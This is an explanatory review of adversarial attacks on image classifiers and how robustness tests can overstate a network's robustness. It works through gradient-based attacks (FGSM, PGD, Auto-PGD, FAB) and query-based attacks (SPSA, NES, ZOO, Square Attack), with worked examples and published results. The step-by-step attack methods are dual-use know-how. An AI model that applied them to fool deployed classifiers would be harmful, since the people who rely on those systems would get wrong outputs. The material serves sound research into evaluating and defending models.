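# Gradient-based and search-based attacks on neural networks: cost, transfer and the reliability of robustness tests

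## What do attacks measure when they test a neural network's robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The limits are often so tight that a person can't see the change. Battista Biggio and colleagues built such inputs against several kinds of classifier in 2013, and at about the same time Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks misclassified such inputs too. A robust model gives the right answer under every change the limits allow. Researchers mostly measure robustness by attacking the model and counting how often it fails.

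In a standard example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by moving each pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The picture looked the same, but the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

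Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of how small changes to an input can have a large effect starts from a weighted sum. If the input has n values, the average weight has size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. A colour photograph at GoogLeNet's resolution has about 150,000 values, so a step of 0.007 raises the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by less than three times the average weight when the weights are similar in size. The researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen inside them.

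Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack because an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

### The limits, and the problem inside them

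Every robustness figure depends on a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker can make, what the attacker can see of the model, and what resources the attacker can use. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand.

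Attacks on images usually have a perturbation budget, written ε, which limits the size of the difference between the original and the altered picture. That size is most often measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms permit quite different changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than about 3% of the range. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker may change one value by half the range and leave the rest unchanged, or spread the change evenly and move each value by about 0.009. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 budget.

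Budgets also differ between datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. MNIST pixels are mostly close to pure black or white, and people can still read the digits after a change of about that size. Tests with these budgets assume that no allowed change alters which digit or object a picture shows.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm budgets are a narrow model of real attackers, who have no particular reason to keep a change small by that measure. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model would withstand realistic attacks.

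With the limits fixed, the attack becomes a problem in optimisation. Take a classifier f, an image x with d pixel values and correct label y, and a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker wants the altered image x′ that solves:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here p is ∞ or 2, and the last condition keeps x′ a valid image. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. If that change is at most ε, the image counts as broken under both formulations.

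An attacker wants to change the label a network assigns, but the label stays the same until it flips, so it can't be used to tell which direction to move the input. The attacker instead optimizes a loss that varies smoothly with the input. One common choice is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, which the attacker lowers until it turns negative. For a neural network, this loss has many local minima, and no practical method guarantees finding the lowest, so an attack returns only the best point it found.

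### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has full access to the network's weights and the details of any defence, and can compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. An attacker outside the system may see only the model's score for each class, or only the final label. Each evaluation of the model on one input is a query, and the owner may limit queries too. "Black-box" covers all of these weaker positions, so the term is rather uninformative unless the writer specifies which outputs the attacker gets. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box level, for partial knowledge of the model, and a no-box level, for an attacker who cannot query it.

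| Kind of attack | How it chooses the altered input | Least access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | Computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and follows it | Full model |
| Estimated gradient | Compares the model's outputs at nearby inputs and infers the slope | Scores; labels for some versions |
| Direct search | Tries a change and keeps it if the output moves the right way | Scores; labels for some versions |
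| Transfer | Builds the example on another model, the surrogate, and uses it on the target | None to the target |

Search-based attacks use only the model's outputs, whether they estimate gradients or search directly. They are called score-based if they use the model's scores and decision-based if they use only the predicted label.

White-box testing is still the most common setting in the field, according to the 2025 paper, because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also give an older reason from cryptography, which is that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, since design secrets tend to leak. A model that no attacker with full knowledge can break also can't be broken by attackers who know less.

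That last claim concerns the best possible attacker. Someone who has the weights can run every attack in the table, but any single gradient-based attack may still do worse than a search that doesn't use the weights, as happened on one well-studied MNIST network.

### Why the figure is an upper bound

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. For a given model, a lower figure means a stronger attack. Researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no allowed change produces an error.

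Testing a network with an attack can overstate its robust accuracy but not understate it, provided that the attack stays within the threat model. When an attack succeeds, it produces an altered image, and anyone can check that the image is within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. When an attack fails, the original image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that would have worked. The images that survive therefore include all the robust ones plus an unknown number of others. Running more attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them breaks it can lower the measured accuracy, but never below the true value.

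Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the size of the overstatement a name. They define the true adversarial risk of a model as its average loss when every input takes its worst allowed form:

R(f) = average over (x, y) of the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y), with x′ within ε of x

A given attack A finds some allowed point A(x), which need not be the worst, and so measures

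R̂(f, A) = average over (x, y) of ℓ(f(A(x)), y)

The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference R(f) − R̂(f, A). If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, and obscurity is the robust accuracy measured with the attack minus the true robust accuracy.

When a network's adversarial examples are hard to find, a weak attack misses some of them, so the measured error rate is biased low. A larger test set reduces random variation in this rate, as it does for ordinary test error, but the rate still converges to a value that is too low.

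One of Uesato and colleagues' cases shows how much a test can overestimate robustness. The high-level guided denoiser, a defence from 2017, passed each image through a cleaning network before classifying it. It had won a competition against more than a hundred attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. Its original evaluation used adversarial examples built on the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet, allowing pixel values to change by up to 2 out of 255, accuracy held at 75%. When they treated the cleaner and the classifier as one network and ran a gradient-based attack through both, accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy can't go below zero, so this is a rare case where the true worst-case accuracy on the tested images is known exactly, and the defence's obscurity to the original attack was the full 75 points.

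The denoiser's gradients were sound, but the original attack targeted a different model. Gradient masking can also hide a model's vulnerability, and it is harder to spot. It occurs when a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain.

### A network with a bound from below

Measuring how far an attack falls short in general requires a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which a verifier can supply for some networks. A simple verifier works through the network layer by layer, computing a range that contains every value each unit could take for any input within the budget. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case these ranges allow, this proves that no allowed change can flip the label. The ranges are deliberately wide, so a failed proof leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. The share of images with a proof is therefore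 a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the standard test AutoAttack, includes one network with a verified lower bound on its accuracy under attack. The network is an MNIST classifier trained by a method from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It classifies 98.38% of the digits correctly without an attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 96.84%, 95.32% and 94.88% under AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, each run alone, and to 93.97% under its one search-based attack. When an image counted as correct only if it withstood all four attacks, accuracy was 93.96%. The verified lower bound is 93.32%.

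So the true robust accuracy lies within a gap of 0.64 points, or 64 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. For each of these images, either an adversarial example exists that all four attacks missed, or none exists and the verifier's ranges were too coarse to prove it. The model's obscurity to AutoAttack is at most 0.64 points, and its obscurity to the weakest of the four attacks is between 2.88 and 3.52 points. Together, the three gradient-based attacks broke only one image that the search had not, so a tester who relied on full access to the weights and skipped the search would have got a worse estimate.

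The bracket is this narrow partly because the task is easy and the network was trained to be verifiable. Another MNIST network in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how the gap opens as the budget grows. They attacked it with 200 steps of a gradient-based method and verified it at three budgets:

| ℓ∞ budget | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.87% | 96.19% | 0.32 |
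| 0.3 | 92.98% | 93.95% | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 87.41% | 90.42% | 3.01 |

Making a network's robustness provable greatly reduces its accuracy on harder images. Zhang and colleagues' best verified CIFAR-10 network had a true robust accuracy between 33.06% and 34.58% at 8/255, but it classified only 45.98% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein tested a network made by adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. It classified 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, and 44.04% under AutoAttack at the same budget. This network is probably more robust than the verified one, but 44.04% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, with no proven lower bound.

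Running a verifier on such a network afterwards seldom helps. Computing the exact range of a network's outputs is NP-complete, so in practice the computation time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and approximations that are fast enough to use can be very loose. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, two verifiers gave valid lower bounds of 89.32% and 2.23% on the robust accuracy of the same small MNIST network, which had been trained with the first verifier's bounds.

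Most networks in robustness papers have no useful lower bound on their robust accuracy, so the reported figure depends on how strong the attack is. Croce and Hein ran four attacks at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. One gradient-based attack left it with 69.62% accuracy and the search-based attack left 66.77%, both close to the 66.9% in the original paper. The other two gradient-based attacks left 29.73% and 29.10%, and the four together left 26.93%.

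## How do gradient-based attacks work?

Croce and Hein ran three gradient-based attacks on Wang and Zhang's network with the same budget and got very different results. The attacks differed in how they chose each step and, more importantly, in the quantity they differentiated.

A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so the backward pass that adjusts the weights in training can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used to turn the panda into a gibbon, computes this derivative once, at the original image. It then moves every pixel value by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

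x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative because an ℓ∞ constraint lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε, and a linear loss rises most when each value changes by the full ε. An ℓ2 constraint limits the overall length of the change instead, so the best step is the gradient scaled to that length.

Take an input with three values, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and a linear classifier with two classes. Its margin is

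m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.95

The margin at x is 0.2, so the classifier is right. Decreasing x₁ and x₃ and increasing x₂ lowers the margin. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves x to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −0.15 and the classifier is wrong. The margin drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, the largest drop possible within the budget.

One step is enough here because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss near the original image may lower it farther from that image.

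### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimisation. An attacker who wants a higher loss is really ascending.) If δ is the change to the image so far and α is the step size, each iteration computes

δᵢ₊₁ = P(δᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δᵢ), y)))

If a change δ exceeds the budget, the projection P replaces it with the nearest change within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, P clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and a similar step keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

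With a step size of 0.04, PGD changes the toy example's predicted label in two steps. The first step moves the input to (0.56, 0.34, 0.46), where the margin is 0.06 and the label is still correct. The second moves it to (0.52, 0.38, 0.42), where the margin is −0.08. A third step would put every value 0.12 from the original, and the projection would reduce this to 0.1, giving the same point that FGSM reached.

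*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Aleksander Madry and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Its version of PGD starts each run at a random point inside the budget. Runs from different starting points can end at different local maxima of the loss, so testers often run the attack several times on each image and count it as successful if any run succeeds.

Madry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly during the attack and then levelled off. They repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. If following gradients could easily lead to a much higher loss, some of those runs should have reached it. A failed attack on those networks is therefore unlikely to be due to an unlucky starting point. However, restarts can't reveal a fault that every run shares, such as a loss whose gradient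 has vanished.

The level at which the loss plateaus also doesn't show how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares the average loss over 20 PGD steps on an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks ended with average losses only 0.052 apart but differed in robust accuracy. An image counts as broken only when its predicted label changes, and the average loss doesn't show how many images that happened to.

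More iterations often add nothing once the loss has levelled off. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) traces this to PGD's fixed step size. A step takes the attack over the edge of the budget, the projection brings it back, and the next step takes it over again, so the attack can end up alternating between two points. Each update is deterministic and depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path.

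Doldo and colleagues stored a fingerprint of every point an attack visited and stopped the run as soon as one recurred. On 12 defended networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps, this gave exactly the same robust accuracies as the full runs. On eight of the networks, at least half of the unsuccessful runs had started to repeat by step 88. Successful attacks typically needed two or three steps. On two other networks, most unsuccessful runs used all 1,000 steps without repeating, so a tester can't assume that a short run is enough.

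### Letting the attack set its own step size

PGD's result also depends on the step size α, and the best value differs between networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with several step sizes on a CIFAR-10 network by Mustafa and colleagues. A step of ε/10 left 17.04% accuracy and a step of 2ε left 4.39%. On a network by Shafahi and colleagues, the smaller step was the stronger attack, leaving 44.45% accuracy compared with 48.83% for the larger one. Someone testing a new defence therefore doesn't know in advance which step size will work better.

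Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to remove this choice, so that the tester sets only the number of iterations. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel value in one move. It also has momentum, meaning that each move keeps part of the previous one. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from xₖ, the next point is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

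Auto-PGD may halve its step size at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together as the run goes on. With 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, for example, that means 16 or fewer of the 22 moves. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since. This second rule is meant to catch cycles in which the loss climbs slowly for several moves and then drops back in one, because such a run would pass the 75% test indefinitely.

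After each halving, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far. It therefore explores the whole budget early in the run and later searches more finely around the best point. A longer run spends more steps exploring before the first halving, so its loss rises more slowly at the start but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each version used a step size of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. With two other losses, it did so on 37 and 35 networks.

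That comparison is demanding because a tester would have to run all six versions to know which was best. But Auto-PGD's average gain was small. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often best and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing only the loss in that version of PGD lowered the average to about 50.4%, a gain roughly five times as large.

Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where PGD worked best with a step of 2ε. On Wang and Zhang's network, with the cross-entropy loss, PGD with that step reduced accuracy to 61.03%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 67.77%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that its gradient is a poor guide. PGD with a huge step would then behave like a random search with some information about direction, and smaller steps would make it less effective.

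Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack at all. In their 2025 comparison, plain PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 left lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven networks, in four cases by more than seven points. One of those four networks, by Carmon and colleagues, also appears in Croce and Hein's study:

| Test of the Carmon network at 8/255, cross-entropy | PGD, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
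|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The two studies agree on PGD but differ by almost eight points on Auto-PGD, although both gave Auto-PGD 500 iterations per image in total and Doldo and colleagues used the published AutoAttack code. The lower figure is better evidence of what Auto-PGD can do, because anyone can check the successful attacks behind it. The higher figure suggests that something went wrong in the later run, which makes the other large gaps in that comparison less convincing too. Doldo and colleagues' evidence about cycles doesn't depend on the higher figure.

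### Which loss to maximise

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class y:

CE = −log p

With two classes, its gradient with respect to the image is

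∇CE = (1 − p)(∇z_other − ∇z_y)

The second bracket contains the useful direction, which raises the wrong class's logit and lowers the right one's. The first bracket shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If m is the margin between the two logits, then 1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ):

| Logit margin m | 1 − p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

An attack that uses only the gradient's sign should be unaffected by a small gradient, unless rounding turns the gradient into zero. Networks usually run in single precision, where the closest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 less than 1. At a margin of 20, the computer therefore rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit becomes zero. The part that raises the other logit stays above zero until the margin reaches roughly 100, where it also becomes too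 small to store. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD stops changing the input.

A network can have margins this large without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 100 multiplies every margin by 100 but changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack work.

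Another remedy is a different loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, uses the margin directly:

CW = −z_y + (highest other logit)

This loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as confidence grows. Its value still changes with the scale of the logits, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here as well. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence by dividing by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

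DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other two have 8 and 2. The CW loss is −2, the DLR loss is −2/8 = −0.25, and 1 − p is about 0.12. If the designer multiplies the logits by 100, the CW loss becomes −200 and the DLR loss stays at −0.25. The value of 1 − p falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision.

AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with a DLR loss that targets a particular wrong class. The cross-entropy version left the Atzmon network with 79.67% accuracy, and the DLR version left it with 41.16%. On Pang and colleagues' 2020 network, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%. A tester who ran only the cross-entropy version would have wrongly called the Pang network highly robust.

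These pairs differ in more than the loss, however. The cross-entropy attack ran once per image, while the DLR attack ran nine times, aiming at a different wrong class each time. Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD with each loss in its untargeted form and five restarts, which allows a fairer comparison. The table adds Wang and Zhang's network and one of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks:

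| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 78.94% | about 40.0% | 44.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 85.58% | about 0.1% | 0.49% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 67.77% | about 63.8% | 36.58% |
| Madry | 87.14% | 44.56% | about 45.6% | 46.03% |

The apparent robustness of the Atzmon and Pang networks still depends on the loss used in the attack, and the simple margin loss does slightly better than the ratio loss. On Wang and Zhang's network, the margin loss does almost as badly as cross-entropy, and only the ratio loss reveals most of the weakness. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn then lowers accuracy under attack from 36.58% to 29.73%. On Madry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy does slightly better than the other two losses.

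So no loss is best on every network, but some fall much further behind at their worst than others. Croce and Hein compared the losses on each network using the best result each achieved with any version of PGD or Auto-PGD. They found that CW was at most 5 points better than DLR and up to 21 points worse.

The choice of loss affected some published claims more than others. The Atzmon and Pang papers reported robust accuracies of 43.17% and 31.4%, both lower than the figures cross-entropy gives. Pang and colleagues had also noted that cross-entropy was unsuitable for attacking their network. Wang and Zhang's published figure, however, was close to the cross-entropy result.

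Testers still run into this problem. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes running Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, so the true robust accuracy must be 0% for any network that can give more than one answer. On one network, the measured accuracy stayed above 0% even after extensive tuning, which means the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. The researchers then switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, but their formula omits the denominator and is therefore the same as the CW loss.

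Other researchers have kept cross-entropy and tried to reduce its numerical errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats floating-point error as a cause of overestimated robustness and describes a loss that rescales the logits to reduce that error. This follows the same principle as the experiment on the Atzmon network, except that the loss determines the scaling factor.

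### Looking for the smallest change

PGD and Auto-PGD work within a fixed budget. Other attacks, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls minimum-norm attacks, look for the smallest successful change. They give a distance for each image, so a single run yields the robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

In the toy example, the margin is 0.2 and each unit of ℓ∞ change can lower it by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.2/3.5 ≈ 0.057. A budget of 0.05 is therefore too small to change the classification, but 0.06 is enough.

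The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced and later included in AutoAttack, applies this calculation repeatedly to a network. At the current point it treats the network as linear. For each wrong class l it estimates the distance to the boundary with the correct class c as

|z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖_q

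where q is 1 for an ℓ∞ attack and 2 for an ℓ2 attack. It picks the class with the nearest boundary and finds two points on that estimated boundary, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image. The next point is a weighted average of the two, plus a small overshoot to help it get across. An older attack called DeepFool works from the current point only, so it finds a boundary quickly but tends to end up further from the original than necessary.

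When FAB reaches a misclassified point, it records the distance from the original image and moves a tenth of the way back towards it. This lets it follow the boundary towards the original image and find smaller and smaller changes. After the last iteration, it searches along the line between its best point and the original image, using three forward passes.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the distance formula equally, so FAB takes the same path whatever the scale. It also has no step size to tune. Croce and Hein showed what this is worth on the Pang network, where they also ran PGD after dividing the logits by a million:

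| Attack on the Pang network | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, rescaled logits | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, rescaled logits | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

Rescaling accounts for most of the difference, and a better step size for most of the rest. FAB needed neither correction.

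On networks with more ordinary gradients, FAB's advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears. Croce and Hein gave FAB and PGD 100 restarts each on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five ℓ∞ budgets per network. FAB was slightly stronger, leaving an average accuracy of 45.47%, compared with 46.07% for PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten restarts, PGD was stronger, leaving 26.91% accuracy to FAB's 27.83%. FAB can also fail badly. In the AutoAttack study, its targeted version left a CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues with 58.13% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0.53%.

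In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) described the gradient-based attacks of the time as "fast but brittle" and the search-based ones as "fairly reliable but slow". Their attack combines the two approaches. It starts from an input on the other side of the model's decision boundary and follows the same route as the boundary attack, a decision-based method from 2018, but uses gradients to choose each step.

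The attack begins with an image that the network already assigns to another class, such as the closest picture of a different object in the dataset. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original image. At each step it computes the gradient of the margin, which is perpendicular to the boundary, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that brings the image closest to the original. This step must stay on the estimated boundary, keep pixel values valid and move no further than a set distance, which defines the trust region.

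The attack takes this route because gradients tend to be more informative near the boundary. PGD usually starts near the original image, where a confident network may provide almost no useful gradient. On the boundary the top two logits are equal, so the network can't be confident in either class.

Brendel and colleagues tested the boundary-following attack on six networks, after trying many settings for each competing attack. They chose each ℓ∞ budget so that the strongest attack would leave about half the images correctly classified. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD left 60.1% accuracy, a version of PGD with an adaptive optimiser left 53.4%, and the boundary-following attack left 49.1%. On an undefended ImageNet network, the same three attacks left 51.0%, 50.2% and 37.0%, respectively. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three accuracies were within 0.1 percentage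 points of each other.

The differences were larger for ℓ2. On the MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 3.24, while the boundary-following attack found them at 1.15. A tester with only the older attack would have thought the network almost three times as robust by that measure. The boundary-following attack was also easier to tune. Making its trust region a hundred times larger or smaller than the best value changed performance by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in the settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced its performance by almost 50%.

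## How do search-based attacks work without gradients?

Search-based attacks query the model instead of using the backward pass that PGD relies on. If the model returns scores, the attacker can see whether a small change lowered the score of the correct class. If it returns only a label, the attacker can learn from small changes only near the decision boundary, where they can flip the label.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

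Two queries are enough to measure how steeply a loss rises or falls in one direction. The attacker adds a small multiple r of the direction to the input, then subtracts it instead, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2r. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, combines many such measurements into an estimate of the whole gradient. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack that lowers the logit margin m. Each iteration works like this:

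1. Draw n random directions v₁, …, vₙ. Each has one entry per pixel value, either +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Query the model at x + rvᵢ and x − rvᵢ for each direction.
3. Multiply each measured slope by its direction: gᵢ = vᵢ · (m(x + rvᵢ) − m(x − rvᵢ)) / 2r.
4. Average the n results to get ḡ, and move the image to x − αḡ, where α is the step size.
5. Project the image back into the budget.

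Because every direction changes all the pixel values at once, a single measurement mixes up their effects. Averaging separates them, since any two values move together in half the directions and apart in the other half. The toy classifier from the previous section has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). With three values there are only four directions to try, as each pair of queries also covers the opposite direction:

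| Direction v | Measured slope | Slope times v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |
| Average | | (2, −1, 0.5) |

The first row alone would move the second value the wrong way, but the average of all four rows is exactly the gradient. A photograph with 150,000 values has too many patterns of signs to try them all, so the attacker makes a noisy estimate from far fewer directions. In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a batch size of 8,192 and up to 100 iterations because they cared more about a reliable attack than about saving computation.

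Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a close relative called natural evolution strategies (NES). It also queries in opposite pairs, but draws the entries of each direction from a Gaussian distribution. The reasoning behind it is a little different. NES aims to improve the average loss over random noise around the current image, and the gradient of that average has a convenient form:

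∇ₓ E[L(x + σu)] = E[L(x + σu) · u] / σ

Here u is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. The right-hand side contains only values of the loss, so the attacker can estimate it from queries. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

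The attack in *ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth-order optimization, picks one pixel value at random and measures the slope for that value alone. The slope is accurate, but measuring the full gradient for a 150,000-value photograph this way would take 300,000 queries, so the attack updates values as it goes.

Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 network that was 75% accurate without an attack. They allowed pixel values to change by up to 2 out of 255 and ran each attack for at most 300 iterations. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

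| Slope measurements per iteration | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The results for SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image, so the choice between ±1 and Gaussian directions made almost no difference here. ZOO did much worse, partly because with 256 measurements in each of 300 iterations it can change at most 76,800 pixel values, about half of those in the photograph. It also ran without two shortcuts that its designers used on ImageNet, so the table probably understates what it can do. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, all three attacks reduced accuracy to 0%.

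### Trying changes and keeping the ones that help

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that never estimates a gradient. The attack makes a random change to the image, uses one query to check whether the margin falls, and keeps the change only if it does. Mathematicians have used this method, called random search, since the 1960s. Random search can be extremely slow in high dimensions, so the attack's speed depends on which changes it tries.

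Under an ℓ∞ budget, successful attacks usually end with nearly every pixel value moved by the full ε, either up or down. Square Attack therefore considers only changes of this kind. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe shifts each colour channel by +ε or −ε, chosen at random. From then on, every iteration does the following:

1. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at a random position in the image.
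2. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
3. Clip the result so that it stays within the budget and remains a valid image.
4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong. The update is 2ε because the budget runs from −ε to +ε. Adding 2ε to a value at −ε brings it to +ε, while a value already at +ε overshoots and clipping returns it to +ε. Each accepted square therefore replaces any earlier changes in that area with a single uniform shift per channel.

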